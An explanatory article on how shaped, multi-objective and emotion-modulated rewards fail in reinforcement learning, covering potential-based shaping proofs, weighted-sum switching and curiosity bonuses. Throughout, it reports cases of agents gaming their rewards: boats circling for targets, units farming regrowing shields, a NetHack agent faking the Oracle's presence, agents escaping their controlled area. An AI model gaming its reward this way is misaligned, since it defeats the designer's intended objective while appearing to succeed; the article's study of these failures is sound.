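# How shaped, multi-objective and emotion-modulated rewards fail in reinforcement learning

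## Rewards with several parts, and where emotion enters them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. In a simple task the reward has a single source, such as winning a game. In practice designers often add several sources together, such as points for completing the task, bonuses for progress along the way, and penalties for damage. Some researchers also include signals modelled on emotions, so that an agent earns reward for novelty, loses it when a simulated fear rises, or counts its gains more heavily when its simulated mood is good. An agent can collect a high total from such a mixture and still fail at the task its designer intended.

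### A cleaning robot on a grid

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot in a setting simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The robot moves on an eight-by-eight grid with two patches of dirt, some vases and an exit. The state consists of the square the robot occupies and which patches it has already cleaned, so there are 256 possible states. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The robot gets a reward of +0.5 for cleaning a patch (once per patch), −1 for breaking a vase and +1 for reaching the exit, where the episode ends.

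The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The value of a policy $\pi$, written $J(\pi)$, is its average return. Discounting keeps the return finite when a task has no end, and it favours policies that reach their goal quickly (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

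The discount factor can decide which patches the robot cleans. Hilpert's team set it at 0.95. Suppose the exit is eight steps from the start, one patch lies halfway along the route, and the other lies on the far side of the floor, so that the robot would clean it at step 12 and reach the exit at step 20. Skipping the far patch gives a return of $0.5 \times 0.95^4 + 0.95^8 \approx 1.07$. Cleaning both gives $0.5 \times 0.95^4 + 0.5 \times 0.95^{12} + 0.95^{20} \approx 1.04$, so the robot does better to leave half the dirt on the floor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 1.40 and 1.74, and the robot does better to clean both.

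### What the designer wants and what the agent maximises

The skipped patch shows why "the goal" of an agent is too vague a phrase. The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not any reward captures it. In the grid, that means a clean floor, whole vases, and presumably much that nobody thought to write down. The task reward is the part of the reward given for the task itself, which here means the points for dirt and for the exit. The training reward is the whole signal that the agent learns to maximise, including every added bonus and penalty, so it also covers the vases. Theoretical papers often use "true reward" for the intended objective written as a reward function, and "proxy" for the reward used in its place during training.

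Designers have good reasons to add terms to the task reward, and one is safety. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. In the grid, if going round a vase delays the exit from step 8 to step 10, the exit's discounted value drops from 0.66 to 0.60. Without a penalty, even that small drop makes breaking the vase the better policy. A penalty of −1 for breaking the vase makes the detour better, but it doesn't discourage the agent from damaging electrical sockets or scratching walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can foresee and penalise every possible disruption.

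Designers also combine rewards because task rewards are often rare. If the reward is zero almost everywhere, an agent that starts out moving at random may never reach a reward it could learn from. Designers then add a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps such as getting closer to the dirt. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits shaping with contributing to some notable successes, including agents that play the video game Dota 2. Designers can also add an exploration bonus, which starts large and shrinks the more often the agent tries an action in a given state.

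*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, warns that every shaping component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. It also makes a case for leaving rewards sparse, citing the Go program AlphaGo, which found its famous "Move 37" because its reward did not prescribe how to play.

### Reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it gets a higher training reward while doing worse by the intended objective. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes, and another that earns reward for each mess it cleans and so makes messes to clean up. (In the grid each patch counts only once per episode, which blocks this last trick.)

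Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal condition. Let $J_1$ be the value of a policy by the proxy and $J_2$ its value by the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. A tie under either reward does not count, because the two rewards must rank the policies in strictly opposite orders.

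Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. The owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen at 1 each. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. The proxy and the true reward rank these two policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no two policies are ranked in opposite orders. A proxy can also fail by ignoring how much more one room matters than another. Suppose the true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy counts every room as 1. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1), while the owner would prefer the kitchen (3 against 2.5). Their rule of thumb for this house is that a designer may leave details out as long as all of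 them together matter no more than any one of the details that stay in.

The condition is met whenever a harmful switch exists, however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through, or whether it will ever reach the best one. They also prove that almost every pair of different rewards meets the condition once the agent may choose among all randomised policies. The definition therefore covers ordinary omissions as well as robots that blind themselves. In the grid, a training reward that ranks "skip the far patch" above "clean both" is hackable if the owner wants both patches cleaned, although nothing about that robot looks like cheating.

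### The weighted sum

A training reward with several parts usually has the form

$$r_{\text{train}} = w_0\, r_{\text{task}} + w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n,$$

where each $r_i$ is one added bonus or penalty and each $w_i$ is its weight. Turning several rewards into one number in this way, or in any other, is scalarisation. Because a return is itself a sum, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its values on the separate parts. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number therefore leaves the best policy as it was, and only their ratios count.

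Those ratios work as prices. In the grid, leaving the discount aside, two patches of dirt are worth exactly one vase, and a third patch that the robot could reach only by breaking a vase would tip the balance. Whoever chose 0.5 and −1 set that price, perhaps without meaning to. The same holds in current systems. *EmoReward* (2026), a method for training video generators to convey emotion, mixes a general video reward with an emotion reward:

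$$R_{\text{total}} = \frac{\alpha R_{\text{vid}} + \beta R_{\text{emo}}}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, a video that loses one point of general quality still earns a higher total reward if it gains more than three points for emotion.

### How an emotion-like variable gets into the reward

The oldest way to bring emotion into a reward is to add a term. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers from about two decades. Wherever emotion changed the reward, it did so only by adding an internal reward to the external one. The internal reward was usually based on one of two ideas.

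The first is homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as blood sugar near a set point. Each internal variable $h_i$ has a desired level $h_i^*$, and the agent's overall drive is its weighted distance from those levels:

$$D_t = \sum_i \theta_i\, |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|.$$

The internal reward is the fall in drive, $D_{t-1} - D_t$. If a robot's battery should be at 10 and has fallen to 4, charging it to 7 gives a reward of 3 (with a weight of 1), while charging a full battery gives no reward. The state must therefore include the battery level, or the robot can't learn when the charging point is worth visiting. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) uses this dependence on the agent's own condition to distinguish such rewards from curiosity bonuses, because an internal need still constrains behaviour when there is nothing new to see.

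The other idea is appraisal, which comes from psychological theories that explain emotions as evaluations of a situation. In an agent, an appraisal is a number that rates the situation, for instance by how novel it is or how well the agent can cope with it, and the internal reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Moerland and colleagues give formulas for two appraisals. Relevance is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the estimated distance to the goal, so a square four steps away rates 0.2. Recency is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent was last on a square, so a square it left ten steps ago rates 0.9 and one it left one step ago rates 0.

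An emotion-like variable can also scale rewards that are already there. Writing $e_t$ for the emotional state and $m$ for the factor that depends on it,

$$r_{\text{train}} = m(e_t)\, r_{\text{task}}.$$

The survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes a model in which emotion adjusts the rewards to imitate how positive and negative feelings rise and fall over time. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant would not change the best policy, but a factor that varies can change it greatly. If a good mood doubled the reward for the exit, a grid robot standing beside the exit in a neutral mood would gain by first spending up to 13 steps improving its mood, since $2 \times 0.95^{13}$ is still slightly more than 1.

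Finally, emotion can change the weights, so that each $w_i$ becomes $w_i(e_t)$. If it scales all the weights by the same factor, a vase still counts as much as two patches of dirt at that moment. If a fear variable triples only the weight on vases, a vase counts as much as six. This re-weighting is the basis of what can be called an affect-modulated goal system, an agent whose emotion-like internal states change which goals it pursues and how strongly. Moerland and colleagues describe an agent in which the weight of each need depended on the need's current level and on a priority that the agent could estimate while running, for example by giving more weight to resources that are hard to find. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites PsychSim, a simulation of social behaviour in which emotional appraisals shift the weights of competing goals. Emotion-modulated reward is a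 convenient name for a training reward that an emotion-like variable adds to, scales or re-weights.

Rewards can also come from people's own feelings, in which case the agent needs no inner state. Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *Play with Emotion*, trained agents in a racing game to reproduce both how people drove and how aroused they were while playing. Chatbots learn from something similar when their training reward comes from human ratings of their answers. Li and colleagues object that such a model learns which comforting phrases get high ratings, but not whether the comfort helped. Amodei and colleagues had earlier described a similar gap between easily checked substitutes, such as "Does the user seem happy?", and how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking at the result in detail.

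Some agents have emotion signals that do not modulate the reward. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) proposes variables for curiosity, stress and confidence that adjust the learning process, for example how readily the agent changes what it has learned. The grid robot has an affect signal called Insight, which is the average size of its recent prediction errors. Hilpert and colleagues designed Insight to show human teachers that the robot is learning even while it fails, and it does not affect the reward.

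### Why researchers build such agents

In the literature up to 2017, the most common reason for giving agents emotions was to improve learning. In their survey, Moerland and colleagues report that emotional agents earned higher average rewards, learned faster, hit fewer obstacles or switched better between goals than agents without emotions. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because most teams built their own test world and the survey found no case of one team reproducing another's emotional scenario. In two of the appraisal-based designs, the emotional agent also had an estimate of its distance to the goal, which the ordinary agent lacked, so this extra information may explain some of its advantage.

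A second motive is survival, mostly in robotics, where a low battery and physical damage are treated as counterparts of hunger and pain. A third is believability. People who interacted with emotional agents found them more convincing or felt more connected to them. Believability is a different intended objective from efficiency, and the two can conflict. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which users found an apologetic, expressive robot more personable than a neutral one, though it took significantly longer to complete the task.

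Later arguments are more ambitious. Li and colleagues think emotion is unnecessary for narrow tools but probably indispensable for autonomous systems that live among people, where it would serve as a controlled internal drive that keeps behaviour directed at goals as conditions change. Their own review suggests this is far off. They rate affect derived from task rewards as "early", meaning single-laboratory prototypes, and they find no implementations of shared benchmarks or of a supervisor that could switch off an emotional module when it exceeds safe bounds. They also report no implementations of homeostatic drives, which is hard to reconcile with the robots and simulated agents that Moerland's survey traces back to 1998, unless they mean only large modern architectures. They record the objection that an agent with negative emotions might put regulating its own state ahead of the task.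 An agent trained on an emotion-modulated reward could do this without malfunctioning, because the reward can include relief from a bad state.

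## Bonuses that can be collected without doing the task

Designers add shaping rewards to guide an agent toward a goal. If the agent can collect such a reward repeatedly, it may earn more by doing so forever than by finishing the task.

Suppose a robot starts on square A, and a goal worth 10 lies far enough away that the robot receives it on its eighth step. The designer also pays a bonus of 1 each time the robot steps onto the neighbouring square B, a landmark that lies off the direct route. The discount factor is 0.9 and the first step's reward counts in full, so the goal is worth $10 \times 0.9^7 \approx 4.78$. A robot that steps onto B, back to A and onto B again earns the bonus on every second step:

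$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26.$$

Circling earns the most reward. Visiting B once and then going to the goal earns less, at 4.87. A robot that maximises this training reward therefore never reaches the goal.

Raising the discount factor to 0.99 led the cleaning robot to finish the job on the grid with the dirt patches, but here it makes the agent do worse. It raises the value of the goal to 9.32 and the value of the loop to 50.25. Without discounting, a loop with any positive net reward is worth more than any finite goal.

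A smaller bonus can make the goal the better choice, but how small it must be depends on the distance to the goal. In this example, the bonus must be below about 0.91. If the goal came on the twentieth step, it would have to be below 0.26. A designer who wants one safe weight for a whole map has to set it for the most distant starting point, where a bonus that small may no longer guide the agent.

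### What agents were paid for and what they learned

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which an agent was trained to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal.

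Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simplified version of the problem in which a bicycle moves along a row of squares. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, enough of these trips earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

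OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the score rewards hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

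*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects accounts of such surprises, many from the researchers who saw them. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, whose team built a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. The team rewarded agents for the hit points and shield points that enemy units lost. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regrow their shields. The agents learned to put off killing these units, let the shields recover and shoot the shields down again. If a unit has 100 hit points and 80 shield points, killing it outright earns reward for 180 points of damage, while each extra round of waiting and shooting earns reward for up to 80 more.

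The same failure occurred more slowly in the dungeon game NetHack. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Because this almost never happens, researchers commonly train agents on the game score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters.

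Each of these agents could collect its bonus repeatedly, because targets reappeared, shields regrew, new monsters arrived, or the agent could turn round and approach the goal again. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a designer can't judge a reward function apart from the environment. They doubt that the CoastRunners boat would have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or if there had been no lagoon.

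Some agents collect a bonus with little effort and without any loop. In a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it learned to flip the red block over instead. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described the reward as the height of the red block's bottom face, and that description has been widely repeated. According to a later correction, the arm instead received a fixed bonus for grasping the block if the bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up. This explains the behaviour better, because a reward proportional to height would have been larger if the arm had placed the red block upside down on top of the blue one. With a fixed bonus, the arm had no reason to lift the block any higher once it had turned it over.

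Agents in the building game Minecraft found a similar shortcut. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded them for obtaining each item in a sequence leading to better tools. Because of a glitch in the game's recipe book, an agent could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward function counted the item as obtained. The agents collected the reward for a crafting table without having a usable one, so they could not make even a wooden pickaxe. Agents that started from a model of the first minutes of human play did not have this problem, which the researchers attributed to that model's stronger tendency to craft items properly.

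Agents can also earn reward without doing the task when there are no shaping bonuses. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the StarCraft battles, recalls experiments without shaping in which the rewards rose as hoped, but the agents had learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle fairly well.

### Novelty that never wears off

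Exploration bonuses, often called curiosity, can fail in the same way. An agent learning the game Pokémon Red may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward such as a gym badge. Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues reprint, therefore added a novelty reward. The program kept shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen was not close to any of them. With this reward, the agent soon left its starting room, but it then stayed in one part of the first town, where water rippled, flowers moved and characters walked about. The animations kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent earned more reward by watching them than by walking to the next town.

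A novelty bonus normally shrinks with repeated visits. Suppose stepping onto B in the example with squares A and B gives a bonus of 1 the first time, 1/2 the second, 1/3 the third and so on. The endless loop is then worth 2.05 instead of 5.26, and the best plan is to visit B once and go on to the goal. But if something on B flickers so that every visit looks like the first, the bonus stays at 1 and circling is the best plan again. Whidden fixed this problem by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new. The animations then stopped producing repeated rewards, and the agent explored the rest of the map.

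An agent that earns reward for observations it fails to predict can keep collecting that reward by watching a screen of random images, which never becomes predictable the way ordinary scenery does. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work in which an agent became "addicted" to such a screen. It also discusses Random Network Distillation (RND), which measures novelty by how badly one neural network predicts the output of another network with fixed random weights. RND is less prone to the noisy TV problem, but agents trained with it became noticeably risk-seeking once they had used up the novelty that was easy to reach.

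An agent that observed "flowers" instead of pixels would not have been drawn to the animations. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the problem would then recur at a more abstract level, since the agent could look for whatever kept its new observations changing.

The appraisals in Moerland and colleagues' survey have the same weakness if they enter the reward as they stand. Recency favours squares the agent has not visited for a while, so a robot that walks round and round a circuit of ten squares earns 0.9 on every step after the first lap. With a weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, those laps are worth 9, nearly twice the 4.78 for the goal. Relevance, which rises as the goal gets nearer, pays 0.5 per step to a robot that waits one step short of its goal, or 5 in total. Entering the goal earns a last rating of 1, so waiting beats any goal worth less than 4. (Rewards for emotional relief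 or craving can set up cycles of their own.)

### Paying for the change in a score

Recency and relevance pay an agent for being somewhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed paying for the change instead. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which rates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ it receives the bonus

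$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping. For any $\Phi$ the designer picks, a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it.

The proof comes down to adding up the bonuses. Let the agent pass through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and discount each bonus as usual:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

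The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The second contributes $+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third takes it away again. Everything in the middle cancels, so the sum telescopes, and after $N$ steps it is

$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their order.

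In the example with the two squares, we can set the potential of B to $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ and that of every other square, including A, to 0. Stepping onto B gives a reward of $0.9 \times 1.11 - 0 = 1$, as before. Stepping back to A gives $0.9 \times 0 - 1.11 = -1.11$, which counts as −1 after discounting because it arrives one step later. Any number of laps now gives a total of zero, while the direct trip to the goal is still worth 4.78. Waiting on B doesn't help the robot either, because each step there gives a penalty of 0.11, and over time the discounted penalties cancel the 1 it gained.

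The formula needs its discount factor. If the designer gave +1 for stepping onto B and −1 for stepping off, the penalty would come a step after the bonus and be discounted to 0.9. Each lap would yield 0.1 and endless laps would yield 0.53, which is enough to outweigh a small or distant goal. Klassen's bicycle has no discounting, so a plain +3 forward and −3 back cancel, and each trip forward and back has a total reward of −2, as it did before the shaping. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based.

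The same result holds for single decisions. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its policy. Klassen presents the proof that shaping changes $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in that state, the best action doesn't change. This holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal, which is reassuring because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

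Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any bonus that is not a potential difference changes the best policies in some environment, so potential differences are the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions. Another form of bonus may still work if the designer knows the environment well. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the converse relies on an assumption about which transitions are possible, and that later work weakened this assumption.

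The designer still has to choose the potential $\Phi$, and the ideal choice is the value of each state under the best policy. After shaping with it, the best action in every state has a value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent hardly has to look ahead. A designer who knew the ideal potential would have no need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. In one of Ng and colleagues' test grids, each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80 percent of the time. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square four steps away had a potential of −5. In another grid, the agent had to pick up flags in order, and the potential rose with the number of flags it had collected.

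The cancellation also works when an agent has several objectives, each with its own reward. If the bonus for each objective is a potential difference, it shifts every policy's value on that objective by the same amount. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues study this case in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem preserves the designer's original task reward, including its faults. Krakovna and colleagues correctly present CoastRunners as a case of shaping that was not potential-based, but this makes the repair sound easier than it is. The agent's training reward was the points for the targets. Converting those points into potential differences would have made them cancel out, and every course would have earned the same total reward until someone added a reward for finishing.

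An agent can also exploit a fault in the task reward itself. Dharna and colleagues describe a NetHack agent that Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained with a bonus based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress in the game. Its task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between levels 4 and 9 of the dungeon. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, which was unprecedented, but without leaving the first level. It hunted and ate a monster called the yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. While an agent hallucinates, all monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance, and sooner or later one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The task reward required only that the Oracle's symbol be beside the agent. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, and the researchers suspect that the better bonus made the agent a better explorer. The trick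 would have been just as good a policy if they had given the bonus as a potential difference, because the reward for the trick came from the task reward.

Episodes that end cause another problem, because the leftover term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ vanishes only if the task never stops or always stops in the same final state. Suppose the robot on square A can also step through a door that ends the episode, and the designer has given the doorway a potential of 6. That step gives a bonus of $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, which is more than the 4.78 for the goal, and no later step takes the bonus back. The same can happen with a time limit, since the agent gains from being in a high-potential state when time runs out. Grześ, whose solution Forbes and colleagues review, sets the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in, so the doorway gives no bonus.

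Potentials that change during training need some care as well. Imagine that B has a potential of 1.11 when the robot arrives, and that its potential has fallen to 0.2 by the time the robot leaves. If the program uses the latest figure, leaving costs 0.2 and the robot keeps most of its bonus. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the cancellation survives if the program deducts the potential that the state had on arrival:

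$$F = \gamma\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent reached the two states. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) adds that their proof does not cover tasks that come in episodes, which include most games.

Researchers also tried to let the potential depend on the agent's actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the earlier extensions into a method for turning any ordinary reward function into potential form, but Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the method does not always preserve the best policy. Their alternative shrinks the weight on the bonus to zero during training, which restores the original task but leaves the agent without guidance for part of that time.

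A guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't limit how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of $Q$, without shaping. If a dead end has a high potential, the agent will therefore keep going there until experience lowers its estimate. Even adding a constant to every potential can affect learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 10 takes 1 off the reward for every step. The policies keep their order, but an agent whose estimates start at zero will find every action it tries worse than estimated and will keep switching to untried ones.

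*RECREG* (2026), a study of agents that must keep to safety rules, compares two potential-based bonuses by training the same algorithm with each. With an automatically generated potential, learning became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy. Learning was steadier and reached the best policy with a potential designed around repeated cycles of the task. Both bonuses have the form that Ng and colleagues recommend, so the difference lies in how well each one guides learning.

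### Curiosity with a final bill

Curiosity bonuses don't fit the original theorem. They depend on everything the agent has seen so far, often through a neural network that is itself still learning, and not just on the current state. Forbes and colleagues found a way round this. Let $F_t$ be the curiosity bonus at step $t$, and let $U_t$ be the discounted sum of all curiosity bonuses from step $t$ to the end of the episode. By the definition of a discounted sum,

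$$F_t = U_t - \gamma U_{t+1}.$$

With $\Phi_t = -U_t$, this is already a potential difference. Nobody needs to know $U_t$ in advance, because the program only ever pays out $F_t$. The one thing left to repair is the end of the episode. In an episode of $N$ steps, numbered from 0, the program pays the bonuses as usual until the last step and then charges

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n .$$

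For example, an agent might receive bonuses of 1 on the first and third steps of a four-step episode with a discount factor of 0.9. On the last step it receives a penalty of $1/0.9^3 + 1/0.9 \approx 2.48$. Discounted to the start of the episode, the penalty is $0.9^3 \times 2.48 = 1.81$, which cancels the bonuses' discounted value of $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$.

A bonus that always nets out to zero still helps because the agent gets it at once and learns only slowly that it adds nothing overall. By then, the agent may have found the real goal. The proof holds only if the bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does later. This is true of RND and most other curiosity bonuses, but not of "empowerment", which rates a state by how much the agent's future actions could influence what happens next.

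The delay can also mislead the agent. Because curiosity bonuses are almost always positive, the agent receives many small rewards and then one large penalty, so it may learn that the places where episodes end are bad. In exploration tasks, those are often the places it needs to reach. The penalty can be very large because it grows with the length of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 640-step episode adds about 615 to the penalty on the last. Forbes and colleagues therefore added a version that first subtracts the average bonus, so that the bonuses along the way and the final penalty both average zero.

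They tested both versions in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The task reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The curiosity bonus was $\alpha/n$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has visited a position in that episode and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Each table cell gives the training steps, in millions, until the agent's performance settled, followed by the average episode length after that. Shorter episodes are better.

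| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95; 35.9 | did not learn | did not learn |
| Ordinary curiosity | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| Converted | 2.29; 37.1 | did not learn | did not learn |
| Converted, average subtracted | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |

With the largest bonus, the agent with ordinary curiosity wandered, taking 62 steps per episode compared with 51 for the averaged conversion, and it took almost five times as long to train. With the smallest bonus, the conversion helped less. Ordinary curiosity trained fastest, and the agent with no bonus ended up with the shortest episodes. Forbes and colleagues think that in an easy task the agent may learn that the bonus is worthless before it has solved the task, and so lose the guidance. The plain conversion has the same theoretical guarantee as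 the averaged one but still failed in two of the three settings, which shows how little the guarantee has to do with learning speed.

These experiments are small. The statistical tests appear to compare episodes within one training run per setting, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

A second test used a cliff-walking task, where the agent must follow an edge to a goal without falling off. With ordinary RND the agent never reached the goal, because exploring earned more reward. The plain conversion also failed. With the average subtracted, the agent did as well as one with no bonus. RND was deliberately chosen as a poor fit for such a small world, so the test shows that the conversion can neutralise a harmful bonus but not whether it can improve a helpful one. On a longer cliff of 4 by 50 squares, where guidance should matter more, the converted bonus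 did significantly better than no bonus. However, none of the agents learned a stable policy, and on average they still fell off.

The same line of work continued with *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, on bonuses that depend on more than the current state, and with *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). The 2025 paper describes both conversions as waiting until the last step of an episode and then subtracting everything the agent has collected, so both need an episode that ends. Whidden's novelty reward in Pokémon could in principle have been converted this way, since it depended only on screens the agent had already seen. But the reward for watching the flowers would have been subtracted only at the end of a very long episode, and raising the novelty threshold was a much simpler fix.

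## Why a weighted sum of objectives can switch behaviour abruptly

Most agents in the last section exploited one faulty term, such as a bonus they could collect repeatedly. A training reward can also fail when every term is sound, because the terms are combined in a weighted sum. A small change in the weights can move the best policy from one extreme to another, and the compromise the designer wanted may not be the best policy under any weights.

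### Three mines and one weight

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes a company that mines two minerals and can send its equipment to one of three mines. One has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and the third has some of both but less in total. The owner prefers the mixed mine because it keeps clients with different interests at least partly satisfied.

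Suppose the copper mine yields 10 tonnes of copper a day and no zinc, the zinc mine yields 10 tonnes of zinc and no copper, and the mixed mine yields 4 tonnes of each. We can write these as (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). An agent chooses the mine and gets a reward of $w$ for each tonne of copper and $1-w$ for each tonne of zinc. The daily rewards are then

$$10w \;\text{(copper mine)}, \qquad 10(1-w) \;\text{(zinc mine)}, \qquad 4w + 4(1-w) = 4 \;\text{(mixed mine)}.$$

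At $w = 0.5$ the copper and zinc mines both earn 5. The zinc mine is best below that weight, and the copper mine is best above it. The mixed mine is never best, because one of the others always earns at least 5. If the designer raises $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51, the company switches from digging only zinc to digging only copper.

The best policy earns a total training reward of 5.1 at weights of both 0.49 and 0.51, so a designer who watched only that total would not notice the switch in behaviour.

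Now suppose the mixed mine yields 6 tonnes of each metal. It earns 6 at every weight, so it beats the zinc mine when $w$ is above 0.4 and the copper mine when $w$ is below 0.6. As $w$ rises, the behaviour still jumps, but in two smaller steps, from the zinc mine to the mixed mine at 0.4 and then to the copper mine at 0.6. If the mixed mine yielded 5.1 tonnes of each, it would be best only for weights between 0.49 and 0.51, and a designer could easily miss it.

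### Why no weight finds the compromise

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. All three mines are on the front, whether the mixed mine yields 4 tonnes of each metal or 6, because switching from any mine to another reduces the yield of one metal. A mine that yielded 3 tonnes of copper and 4 of zinc would not be on the front, because a mixed mine yielding 4 tonnes of each produces more copper and just as much zinc.

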